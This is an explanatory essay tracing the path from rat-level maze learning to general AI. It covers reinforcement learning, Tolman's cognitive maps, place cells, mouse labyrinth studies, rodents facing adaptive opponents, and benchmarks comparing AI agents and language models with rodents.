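# From rat-level maze learning to general AI that can win strategic contests between groups

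## The two ends of the comparison

In 2016, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, set rat-level intelligence as a goal for his field. He saw it as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Much of what people do with their general intelligence involves other people. They bargain, hold alliances together, and compete as teams, companies or states. A rat finding its way through a maze does none of this, and an AI that matched the rat would still need several separate abilities to do it.

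The goal of rat-level intelligence comes from a public lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (Hassabis, 2016). Hassabis gave it at the Sheldonian Theatre in Oxford on 24 February, less than two weeks before DeepMind's program AlphaGo was to play the Go champion Lee Sedol. He spent most of the hour on Go, but first he showed a video of a program moving through a 3D maze. The program received only the pixels on the screen. It collected green apples for points and looked for the exit, a small red floating object. Hassabis compared this with what a rodent can do and said that DeepMind would next try to build "a kind of rat level intelligence", adding that rats are pretty smart.

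*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a paper from the same month, describes a task that closely resembles the video. Every 60 seconds the program faced a newly generated maze of rooms and corridors. Apples were worth 1 point each and a portal was worth 10. When the program entered the portal, it reappeared at a random spot in the same maze, and all the apples were restored. So the best approach was to find the portal early and keep going back to it, which takes memory as well as exploration. The trained program averaged about 50 points, the equivalent of five trips through the portal.

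The choice of a rat reflected Hassabis's background in neuroscience. He had written a PhD on the hippocampus, a brain region that matters for memory, imagination and navigation, and he used neuroscience to judge which methods were worth years of a laboratory's work. His main example was reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Dopamine neurons carry out a form of it, and he concluded that reinforcement learning, if it worked perfectly, would be enough for human-level intelligence. The evidence shows only that brains use the method, perhaps along with much else. Later in the lecture, Hassabis said that full intelligence would also need memory and other advances.

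### What became of the rat-level goal

In Oxford, Hassabis gave no test or date for the goal. Two months later, he described a more ambitious version. *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI*, a 2016 forum post, quotes him as wanting "An AI that can do everything a rat can do". This is much harder than learning a maze, because a rat also finds food, escapes predators, raises young and gets along with other rats, all with one brain and one body. The post's author thought the goal was short-term and that achieving it would bring general AI much closer.

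DeepMind appears never to have announced that it had met the goal. In *DeepMind's work in 2016*, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017) reviewed the year without mentioning rats and wrote that the company remained "a long way" from anything resembling intelligence. The maze research continued, but with humans as the standard of comparison. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) modelled one of their mazes on the T-shaped maze that psychologists use with rodents, but compared their programs' scores with those of a professional game player rather than a rat.

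DeepMind came nearest in May 2018 with *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), which reported a program that beat a professional game player at finding goals in virtual environments. When the researchers opened a barrier, the program took the new shortcut, as an animal would. The result was strong, but it covered one ability and left out most of what "everything a rat can do" would include.

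A later project by researchers at Harvard and DeepMind reproduced how a rat moves, but not how it solves problems, so it was further from the goal than it sounds. Their "virtual rat" (Harvard Gazette, 2024) is an artificial neural network that drives a realistic simulated rat body. They trained it on recordings of real rats in motion, and its internal activity predicted activity in the animals' brains.

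When asked about progress toward AGI in the same year, Hassabis said, "We're still not even at cat intelligence yet, as a general system". The Tom's Hardware article that quotes him is titled *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat*, which overstates the level he described. His remark doesn't establish how AI compared with rats, but it suggests that he didn't think AI had moved past the animal stage.

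Hassabis's forecasts for human-level AI moved much faster. In the 2016 lecture, he said it was "decades away". By February 2026, he put it five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). By October, he put it two to three years away, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). These are one man's expectations, not measurements, but they show that he came to think AGI was near without ever having said that AI had reached rat level.

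### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent is anything that observes a situation, chooses actions and receives consequences, such as a rat, a person or a program. *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes the public release of DeepMind Lab, maze software in which the agent's body is a floating orb with a camera. At each moment the agent receives an image from its own point of view and sometimes a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. It can then move or turn, which changes what it sees next.

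A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that rewarding actions become more likely, without anyone showing the agent the right answer. The usual aim is to make the following sum as large as possible on average:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

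Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can choose either a 1-point apple one step away or a 10-point portal 20 steps away. The apple counts for 0.9 and the portal for about 1.2, so the agent should go for the portal. If the portal were 25 steps away, it would count for only about 0.7, and the apple would be the better choice. Researchers usually set γ closer to 1, but even at 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away keeps less than a twenty-thousandth of its value. This hardly matters in a 60-second maze, but it matters a great deal in a contest whose outcome depends on a decision made months earlier.

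Some agents also have a world model, an internal representation of what will follow from their actions. Hassabis said that an agent builds the best model it can from incomplete and noisy observations, then uses it to predict what would happen next and to plan. A cognitive map, an animal's internal picture of a place, is one kind of world model. But an agent can do well without much planning. DeepMind's program for Atari video games learned what to do when the screen looked a certain way, and Hassabis called it a stimulus-response system.

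The same program illustrates sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of skill. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the program still missed most balls after 100 games. After 300 it was about as good as any human. After another 200 it had discovered how to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall, a strategy its developers had not known. Most people, by contrast, understand what the bat is for within a game or two. Two agents with equal scores may therefore differ greatly in how much experience they needed, and an agent that needs hundreds of attempts is at a serious disadvantage when it gets only one.

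### Narrow and general ability

Narrow ability covers one task or a small family of tasks, while general ability carries over to many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Hassabis's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. It could not have played noughts and crosses unless its engineers had reprogrammed it from scratch. Kasparov could play chess at almost the same level and also speak several languages, drive a car and tie his shoelaces. The Atari program falls between Deep Blue and Kasparov, since it learned many different games with the same settings but nothing outside Atari.

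High scores do not show which kind of ability a system has. According to the Chinese-language report *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), Hassabis dismisses results on fixed sets of science, mathematics and programming questions as optimisation for narrow tasks. In Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, he says AGI must have every cognitive ability that humans have, including creativity and long-term planning. This standard is stricter than the working definition given above.

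Most current candidates for general AI are built around large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent is such a model connected to tools or a game so that it can act over many steps. The software that connects it is called the harness, and it controls what information the model receives, what it retains and how it acts. In a board game, for instance, the harness might describe the position in words, keep a file of each rival's promises, and pass the model's chosen move to the game.

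A harness can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. In February 2026 Hassabis complained that developers train models and then release them "frozen", unable to keep learning from experience. A harness that stores notes lets a frozen model consult them later, though the model itself has learned nothing. A good result in a long game therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and a different harness might produce a different result.

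### The lower end: one learner in a fixed place

The lower end of the comparison is a task with one learner, a fixed place, a clear reward and many attempts. One example is the Morris water maze, a standard test of animal learning. An experimenter puts a mouse or rat into a round pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden under the surface, and the animal swims until it finds the platform. Over repeated trials it learns to use surrounding cues and gets there faster and more reliably, as *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. The pool stays the same, the goal is clear, and a failed trial does the animal little harm beyond an unpleasant swim.

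DeepMind researchers have also used this test on machines. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) includes a virtual copy of the pool, where the agent earns a reward for stepping onto the hidden platform and the trial then restarts.

Not every maze task is exactly at the lower end. Mirowski and colleagues used some mazes in which only the starting point changed and the goal stayed fixed, which fit the definition well. The randomly generated mazes of February 2016 require more, because an agent sees each one for only a minute and cannot memorise it, so it has to learn how to explore mazes in general. But even in these mazes, the walls do not respond to the agent's plans, and no opponent is trying to make it fail.

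### The upper end: groups in competition

The upper end is a long contest among several groups, each with its own goals. The members of each group must cooperate with one another while their group competes with the rest. Some information is hidden, the groups make promises that nobody enforces, and the players meet rules or situations that are new to them.

The board game Diplomacy comes close to this if a small team rather than one person runs each side. Seven powers fight over Europe as it stood before the First World War. Before each round of moves, the players talk, often in private, then write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. Single units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended position usually needs support, which often has to come from another power. A player may promise support and then not give it. The rules don't penalize this, and the victim can only remember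 it or tell others.

If France's team has agreed with Germany's to attack England, the French must judge whether the Germans mean it and whether England has offered Germany a better deal. They must also settle their own disagreement about whether to leave troops on the German border, which is prudent but may look to the Germans like bad faith. No single move earns a reward that shows whether the team chose well. The team may not find out until many rounds later, and even then it may be unclear which decision was responsible.

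McDowell (2026) published a conversation at Stanford in which Hassabis called games like Diplomacy, poker and Go microcosms of many real situations, and said he would teach them in a business school. He said games had suited DeepMind's early programs because they are self-contained, have clear objectives, and can be practised safely many times. Real contests between companies or states mostly lack these advantages. A government cannot fight the same war 1,000 times to improve its policy, and its ministers may disagree about what counts as winning. Even Diplomacy has fixed rules, so a team could prepare for it for years. A Diplomacy contest would fully reach the upper end of the comparison only if the organisers changed the map or the rules partway through.

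Winning strategic contests between groups differs from rat-level maze learning in five ways. First, the agent deals with other minds, which have their own aims and adapt to what it does (game theory studies such situations). Second, it works as part of a team. Third, it has to communicate and judge what others tell it. Fourth, it must carry out plans over far longer periods. Fifth, it has to cope with new situations that its earlier practice doesn't fit.

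## How a rat learns a maze

A rat could learn a maze as a habit, meaning a fixed series of turns that food has strengthened, or it could learn the layout and work out its turns from that. A rat with only the habit has a policy but no world model. Knowing the layout adds a world model, which the rat can still use when the goal moves or a passage closes. Experiments since 1930 suggest that rats do learn the layout, although they also form habits once they know the way.

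### Learning without a reward

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik compared three groups of rats in a maze over many days. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, summarises the results. The first group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, and its errors fell steadily. The second group never got food and kept making many errors. The third group got no food until day 11, and on day 12 its errors dropped sharply.

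Simple habit learning cannot explain that drop. If food works by strengthening the turns that led to it, rats that had found food only once should have just begun to improve slowly, like the first group on its second day. They must have learned much of the layout during the ten days without food, when they had no reason to show it. Tolman called this latent learning.

Tolman and Honzik assembled their three groups from two separate studies, which weakens the comparison between groups, but the sudden drop happened within a single group. A more serious objection is that rats may find exploring rewarding in itself, in which case the unfed animals did not go without reward. But that reward would strengthen wandering rather than teach a rat the shortest way to the end.

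Tolman's 1948 article *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* described an experiment in which rats learned a route to food, and then the experimenters blocked it and offered a choice of other paths. The rats chose path 6, which pointed towards the food, as Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) recounts. If they had learned only a habit, they should have taken path 9 or 10, which were most like the old route. Tolman concluded that "something like a field map of the environment" forms in the rat's brain. Researchers now use the word "map" loosely, according to a 2024 review, *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, to mean any pattern of brain activity that corresponds to the real world well enough for the animal to draw conclusions from it, such as the shortest path from A to B.

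Many philosophers and psychologists regard the 1948 article as Tolman's break with behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour through stimuli and responses. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes this interpretation of what Tolman meant but does not dispute how the rats behaved.

A rat needed only a sense of the food's direction to pass the blocked-path experiment. A 2026 study, *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, addressed this limitation by training eight mice in four mazes, one after another. The researchers designed one maze to distinguish animals that know the corridors from animals that just head towards the goal. The mice reduced their unnecessary steps in all four mazes, and most in that one, which suggests that they were learning the corridors.

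### Place cells, replay and the pause at a junction

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat's hippocampus that O'Keefe named place cells. Each becomes active when the rat is in a particular place, and responds to the same place on later visits. Together, the cells can indicate where the rat is. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky claimed to have found the map that Tolman had proposed.

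Position alone is not enough in a maze, because two spots on either side of a wall can be close in a straight line and far apart on foot. Gao (2022), in *A Computational Model of Learning Flexible Navigation in a Maze*, took this into account with a simple formula for a place cell's activity:

r = exp(−D/σ)

Here D is the walking distance between the rat and the cell's preferred spot, and σ sets how quickly the activity fades with distance. Suppose σ is half a metre and the rat is 10 centimetres from the spot, but behind a wall that forces a 2-metre detour. The cell is then at about 2% of its maximum activity, whereas it would be at 82% if D were the straight-line distance. As Gao's simulated rat explores, cells that are often active together form stronger connections, so the network comes to link places that are neighbours along the corridors.

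Place cells also fire while a rat sleeps or sits still, often in much the same sequence as when it walks a route. Researchers call this replay. In a maze with movable walls, the replayed routes went around the barriers and changed when the layout did. In Gao's model, the simulated rat uses replay to learn which places lead to reward. When a replayed route approaches the goal, a dopamine signal strengthens the connections from those place cells to the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. Later, the simulated rat replays several possible paths and usually follows the one that excites the striatum most. The simulated rat coped with changes to the maze, so the mechanism could work, but that doesn't establish that real rats use it.

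An animal has far more memories than it has time to replay. Mattar and Daw (2018) proposed in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* that it should replay the memories that would most improve its later decisions.

Something similar seems to happen when a rat has to choose a path. At a junction it sometimes stops and looks back and forth. In the 1930s psychologists, who could observe only the animal's movements, named this vicarious trial and error because the rat appeared to be trying out the options in its head. In 2007, as Redish recounts in *Vicarious trial and error* (2016), researchers discovered that place cells represent the possible paths in turn during these pauses.

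Rodents pause mainly when a choice is difficult, such as early in learning a maze or after the rewards have changed, according to the review *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*. Once a simple rule such as "turn left here" is enough, they no longer pause. The place-cell activity that represents locations ahead of the animal also fades. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) describe this fading as a change from deliberation to habit in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*. This would explain why an experienced rat can seem to be a creature of habit even though it learned the maze by other means.

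It is less clear how much of this requires the hippocampus. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately when the reward's location kept changing. But Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (September 2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, reported that mutant mice with neither a hippocampus nor a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, could still learn a complex 3D labyrinth within hours. These mice applied what they had learned to similar problems and remembered the task for weeks. They were slower than ordinary mice, mainly because they explored less efficiently. Since they were mutants, other parts of their brains may have taken over these jobs early in life. Even so, fast maze learning doesn't strictly require place cells in the hippocampus.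 The experiments also support Tolman, since modelling suggested that ordinary mice learned much of the labyrinth before their first reward.

### Mice in a labyrinth

The most detailed measurements of rapid maze learning come from mice rather than rats. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse's cage to a dark labyrinth and left the animal alone for seven hours. The entrance corridor divided in two, each branch divided again, and so on through six levels, making 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end had a spout that released a drop of water when the mouse poked it with its nose, then gave nothing for 90 seconds.

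Ten of the mice were thirsty. Ten others had water in their cages and could get none in the maze. One mouse in this second group barely entered the maze, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Nobody trained the animals or gave them any sign that the maze contained water.

All ten thirsty mice found the spout within about 33 minutes. At first, a trip from the entrance to the water could take hundreds of moves between junctions. After about ten rewards, wrong turns had fallen by almost two-thirds, and the mice were soon taking the direct route on most trips. Late in the night, about three-quarters of their trips to the water were perfect, and the fastest took two seconds.

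A mouse that always moved forward and chose left or right at random would take the direct route with probability

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

which is about 1.6%. A real mouse can also turn back at each junction. If it picked among all three options at random, its chance of six correct choices in a row would be only 1 in 729. Luck therefore can't account for the three-quarters of trips that were perfect.

The mice might have been following a scent trail, so the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees for four animals that already knew the way. Any scent marks on the maze now led to the wrong dead end. Three of the four went directly to the correct spout on their first entry, and the fourth made one mistake first. The mice did notice the change, visiting the wrong end more often than before and collecting fewer rewards, but they still went to the correct end five times as often as the wrong one.

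Some mice improved very suddenly. One found the water after 75 seconds but at first returned only occasionally. At 1,380 seconds, its rate of rewards rose fivefold. At 2,070 seconds, it started making long, direct trips to the water from distant parts of the maze about five times as often. The paper identifies clear jumps in at least five of the ten thirsty mice and more gradual improvement in the others, although Caltech's article *Mice Can Learn Much Faster than Previously Thought* says every mouse had such a "lightbulb moment". The researchers call the jumps sudden insight, which is their interpretation of a measured change in behaviour.

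The mice found their way home even faster. Nearly all of the 19 mice went straight to a dead end on their first venture past the entrance, then returned to the cage without a wrong turn. They weren't just retracing their steps, since the routes in and out often shared only the central junction. Getting home may be easier than it sounds, because every junction was T-shaped, and for a mouse coming back from a dead end, the stem of the T always led towards the exit. A mouse that turned into the stem every time would get home without remembering anything about its route.

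Rosenberg and colleagues compared this with a standard laboratory task in which a mouse turns a small wheel one way or the other, depending on where a light appears. Mice need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to learn this, and still get only about 80% right. The researchers measured learning in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The wheel task involves one bit and may take 5,000 rewards to learn, while the route to the water, with six junctions of three options each, involves nearly ten bits and took about ten rewards.

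Counting only rewards exaggerates the difference, because the mice also learned from exploring. They made about 2,000 decisions an hour in the labyrinth. Even if learning the route took a full hour, they would have needed about 200 decisions per bit, still only about one-fiftieth of the 10,000 needed in the wheel task. A mouse's sample efficiency therefore depends heavily on whether the task suits it, and the labyrinth does because mice are burrowing animals and it is a dark network of tunnels.

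### What is built in and what is learned

Mice don't need a reward to explore. The animals with water at home spent 44% of the night in the labyrinth, almost as much as the thirsty ones. Both groups moved in much the same way. They preferred going forward to turning back, tended to alternate left and right turns, and slightly favoured side branches over going straight on. An animal with a perfect memory and full knowledge of the maze would need 32 visits to dead ends to see half of them. The typical mouse needed about 83, and a random walker would need about 139. A simulated walker with the same turning preferences as the mice was almost as efficient as they were.

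These preferences varied by only about 3% between animals. This similarity could mean they are inborn, but mice that grew up in similar cages could also have learned similar habits. Caltech's article leaves the question open.

Studies of young rats give better evidence of a built-in timetable. A 2014 review, *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*, found that pups start exploring outside the nest towards the end of their third week, often almost overnight. From day 16, they return from short trips by a more direct path than they took on the way out. By day 21 most can learn the Morris water maze, though they don't perform like adults until about six weeks. According to *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties*, pups' place cells switch to a new pattern of activity in new surroundings even before weaning,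 as adults' do. But the pups have had some practice by then, since they move around in the nest from the first days of life.

Escape behaviour combines inborn rules with fast learning. In a 2022 study, *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice learned the layout of an arena by exploring it before anything had threatened them. When a threat came, they tended to take the shortest route to shelter. They had to learn where the routes went, but didn't need to be taught to prefer short ones. Rodents seem to have evolved an urge to explore and some good rules for using what they learn. They still need experience of a particular maze to know its layout and where its water is.

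### Rodents against other players

Rats can also cope with an opponent that adapts to them. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats choose between a left and a right port while a computer tried to predict each choice from the animal's earlier ones. The rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong. Let p be the probability that the rat goes left and q the probability that the computer predicts left. The rat's chance of winning is

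p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If p is ½, the rat's chance of winning is ½ whatever the computer does. If the rat favours one side, a computer that detects the bias can push that chance below ½. The rat's equilibrium strategy is therefore to choose a side at random with equal probability. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The rats' choices were predictable at first. Against the weakest of three programs, they won 41.6% of the time in their first session and did better later. Some reached 60%, which random choice wouldn't produce except by luck, so these rats had learned to anticipate the program's predictions. The strongest program combined many weak patterns into one prediction. The rats couldn't outguess it, and when playing against it they chose almost at random and stopped using past results to choose.

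Rats using this defence kept ignoring results even after results became useful again. The researchers secretly changed the task so that one sequence, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. Rats that had been playing the middle program found the sequence and raised their reward rate to about 24% within three sessions. Rats that had been playing the strongest program stayed at 14.5%, no better than random choice.

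Mice can learn to be unpredictable too. In *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, Aloor, Sit and colleagues (2026) trained mice against a similar computer opponent, and the mice gradually replaced their predictable patterns with nearly optimal random play. Monkeys in the same game used a similar random strategy. The mice's brains still responded strongly to each reward, but the strength of that signal no longer predicted the next choice.

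Rodents can also take a live opponent into account. At the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London, researchers put pairs of mice in an eight-sided arena where projected patterns marked one patch as a large reward and another as a small one. Only the first mouse to reach either patch got a reward. In *What can mice teach us about football?*, Cashin-Garbutt (2025) reports that mice trained alone understood the race without further training. When competing, they chose the large reward less often than when alone, especially against a fast opponent.

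To test whether this was strategic thinking, the researchers simulated a mouse that learned from rewards but couldn't perceive its opponent. Like the real mice, it shifted towards the small reward once it began losing races, but it couldn't adjust to where the opponent was on each trial, as they did. *Mice dynamically adapt to opponents in competitive multi-player games* (2025) concludes that simple reward learning can't explain the real mice's behaviour. They were responding to a rival's position and speed, which doesn't require any idea of what the rival intends.

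Evidence from the wild raises the same problem. Cameras near a forest in Warsaw recorded mice evading pursuers with what researchers call a deceptive dodge. *Catch me if you can*, their 2024 paper, suggests that the deception may be intentional, but a mouse could dodge effectively without knowing what its pursuer expects.

Other players can be partners as well as rivals. Mice can learn to coordinate their actions with each other, according to UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*. Rats can also play hide-and-seek with people. In experiments by Annika Reinhold, Michael Brecht and colleagues, described in Bernstein Network's *Rats play hide and seek* (2019), each round began with the rat in a box. The rat had to search if the experimenter closed the lid and hide if the lid stayed open, and it was rewarded with a tickle in either role.

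The rats learned both roles quickly. They squealed when they found the experimenter but kept quiet while hiding, and after being found they often ran off and hid again, even though this delayed the tickle. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to particular events in the game, such as the lid closing. Brecht thought this suggested that the rats understood the rules, but it shows only that their brains distinguished the events that mattered.

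A good hider might also consider where the seeker will look, an ability that scientists have mostly attributed to primates. Brecht thinks the game could help show whether rats have it. Rats may not need this ability to play well, because they could learn which hiding places work just from how long people take to find them.

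## How machines learn mazes and how they compare with rodents

A mouse can learn the way through a large labyrinth in one night, from about ten rewards. A machine can learn the same labyrinth, but the usual methods take far more practice, and the result depends heavily on how much information the designers give it about its location. Researchers have given rodents and AI systems the same or similar tasks several times. The machines matched or beat the animals in some of these comparisons, but in one they earned nothing until they got extra help.

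### Q-learning in a corridor

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a number, Q(s, a), for every action *a* in every situation *s*. The number estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and then makes the best choices it knows. After each step, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation it led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The square brackets contain the agent's error, the difference between what the step now seems to be worth and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects with each update.

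Suppose a corridor is three steps long with a reward of 1 at the end, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. On the first run, the first two steps earn nothing and lead to places still worth 0, so their values stay at 0. The last step earns the reward, so its value rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second run, the middle step leads to a place worth 0.5, so its value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, while the last step's value rises to 0.75.

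| | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After very many runs | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value spreads backwards from the goal by only one step per run. If the goal were 50 steps away and the agent always walked straight to it, the first step would have no value until the 50th run. The agent also has to find the goal by chance before value can start to spread.

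Replay speeds this up. The agent stores each step it takes and later applies the same update to the stored steps, without moving. If it replays the middle step and then the first step after a single run of the corridor, their values become 0.225 and 0.101. Without replay, the first step would reach that value only after three runs. The order matters, because replaying the first step before the middle one would leave the first step's value at 0. A rule for choosing which memories to replay therefore helps, such as the one that Mattar and Daw proposed for animals.

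An agent with a learned world model can also practise sequences of steps that it has never taken in that order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 1990 experiment by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose agent learned where each action in a maze led and used that model to practise between real steps. With 50 imagined steps for every real one, it was close to its best after about three attempts, while plain Q-learning needed about 25. The agent needed less experience but more computing, and its model had to be accurate. When the maze changed, it could recover if it received a small bonus for exploring.

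A world model also makes latent learning possible. Tolman and Honzik's rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food there. In their place, a plain Q-learning agent would have kept every value at 0 and learned nothing, while an agent with a model could have learned the corridors and used that knowledge as soon as food appeared. *Latent learning: episodic memory complements parametric learning* (2025) tests neural networks for this ability in mazes that each contain 20 objects. The agent practises finding 15 of them and then has to find the other five, which were present during practice but were never its target. The paper argues that to reuse experience this flexibly, networks need a memory for particular episodes in addition to what they store in their connections.

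### Deep networks and their appetite for practice

A table of values works only if the agent can recognise each situation. An agent with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the values from the input. Between 2016 and 2018, DeepMind used this and related methods to train agents in 3D mazes. The last of these agents was the program that took newly opened shortcuts.

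These methods need a great deal of practice. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained for 3 million steps in a simple 2D version of the pool. Each attempt lasted at most 200 steps, so each agent had at least 15,000 attempts. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) describes one standard protocol in which a mouse gets 25 swims, five in each of five sessions. The mouse starts with an advantage, though, because it can already see and swim, while the agents had to learn what their inputs and movements meant.

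The agents did resemble animals in how they improved. Early in training they mostly circled or got stuck, and later they increasingly headed for the platform, as rodents and people do. Some units in their networks came to respond to particular places or directions without being programmed to, and agents with more direction-sensitive units took direct routes more often.

Designers can reduce the practice an agent needs by drawing on what is known about the brain. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (2026) describes an agent with replay and simulated place cells at several scales. The agent learned in an open arena modelled on the water maze, a much easier environment to learn than a labyrinth. After one period of random exploration, it had just 50 attempts with a reward, and its routes became shorter mainly in the early attempts.

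### People, mice and AI in the same labyrinth

In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a virtual version of the labyrinth that Rosenberg and colleagues had used with mice. People recruited online explored it for an hour as a first-person game. They could see only one and a half tiles ahead, to mimic a mouse feeling its way in the dark. They earned money for reaching the place where the water had been in the mouse maze and for returning home, but had to alternate between the two.

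The people collected an average of 16.4 rewards in the maze and the mice 18.6, which is about equal, though the people varied more. Five of 17 people and three of ten mice showed a sudden jump in performance. Rosenberg and colleagues had counted at least five such mice, so the number depends on what counts as a jump. Both species got home from their first trip faster than they had found the reward. Some people followed the walls, a strategy they knew from other mazes, and this slowed them down because it leads into one dead end after another in a labyrinth with 64 dead ends and no loops.

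The AI agents were a deep Q-network and o1-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024 that reasons in steps before it answers. The researchers first told each agent only whether the squares in front of it, behind it and to either side held a wall, a reward or nothing. Neither agent collected any rewards. When the researchers added the agent's coordinates and the direction it was facing, the network learned the best route after 100,000 steps. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than mice and people averaged over a similar time.

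Coordinates help so much because many junctions look identical from inside the maze. A policy based only on the current view has to make the same choice at all of them, even if the route goes left at one and right at the next. A mouse can tell them apart by keeping track of its own movements, which biologists call path integration. With coordinates, the AI agents had their position without having to track their movements.

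Even then, the network needed much more experience than a person. At the game's speed of 1.5 tiles a second, a person who never stopped would cover 5,400 tiles in an hour. The network took about 18 times as many steps, though that count also included turns. It ran quickly, taking one minute for 100,000 steps on a single graphics processor. The language model's 600 steps took about seven hours and cost $15, by which point the record of its moves had reached the model's input limit.

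The experiment shows less about AI in general than its title suggests. It tested only two agents, and o1-mini is now an old model. Guimarães and colleagues also acknowledge that an algorithm like Sutton's could easily solve the maze by exploiting its grid structure. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) reduces the same labyrinth to 127 points, one for each junction or dead end. The hard part for these machines was knowing where they were, since an agent that always knew which point it was at would have only 252 values to learn.

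### Nine rodent tests as text

Newer language models have done much better on rodent tests, but they were given more information. Bugaud's CheeseBench turns nine laboratory tests into grids of text characters. The tests include the Morris water maze, several other mazes, a chamber with levers, and a shuttle box, where the animal must cross to the other side when a signal warns of a shock. Each time, the model receives the same instructions to maximise reward and keep track of its position, but it isn't told what the goal is. It can turn, step forward or stay put, and it can keep 500 characters of notes.

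Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with a rodent reference of 78.9% and 38.0% for random moves. GPT-5.2-Codex and two other Claude models also beat the rodent reference. In the radial arm maze, four of the eight arms contain food, and an agent must remember which arms it has visited to do well. Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial of this maze, compared with 70% for rodents and 10% for the best of six models that anyone can download.

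However, the text version changes what some of the tests measure. Its default view is a map of the whole layout from above, which a rat in a maze never sees. In the water maze, a rat has to remember where the hidden platform is, but the map marks it with a symbol, so a model can read off its location. A simple program that searched for a path to any visible goal succeeded every time in this maze. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests designed for one kind of mind can make another seem more or less capable than it is.

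The scoring also favours the models. Each model tried every task in three views (the map, a cropped view centred on the agent and a rough 3D view), and only its best view for each task counted. If a model's true success rate were 70% in every view and it had ten trials in each, luck alone would raise the average score of its best view to about 82%, which is above the rodent reference. According to Bugaud, counting only the map view lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent figure.

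Each view also had only ten trials, so a model that succeeded in nine could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 60% to 98%. Over all nine tasks, Opus 4.7 succeeded in 78 of 90 trials, compared with the 71 expected from the rodent reference.

Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves rather than by testing rodents on these tasks, and calls them order-of-magnitude reference points. The curves often measured something else, such as the length of a swim. The shuttle-box figure of 70% comes from rats on an exercise programme, while inactive rats scored about 53%. The PyPI download page for *CheeseBench* gives the same nine percentages as the paper but cites different studies for five of them. The rodent figures are therefore too rough to support a lead of eight points.

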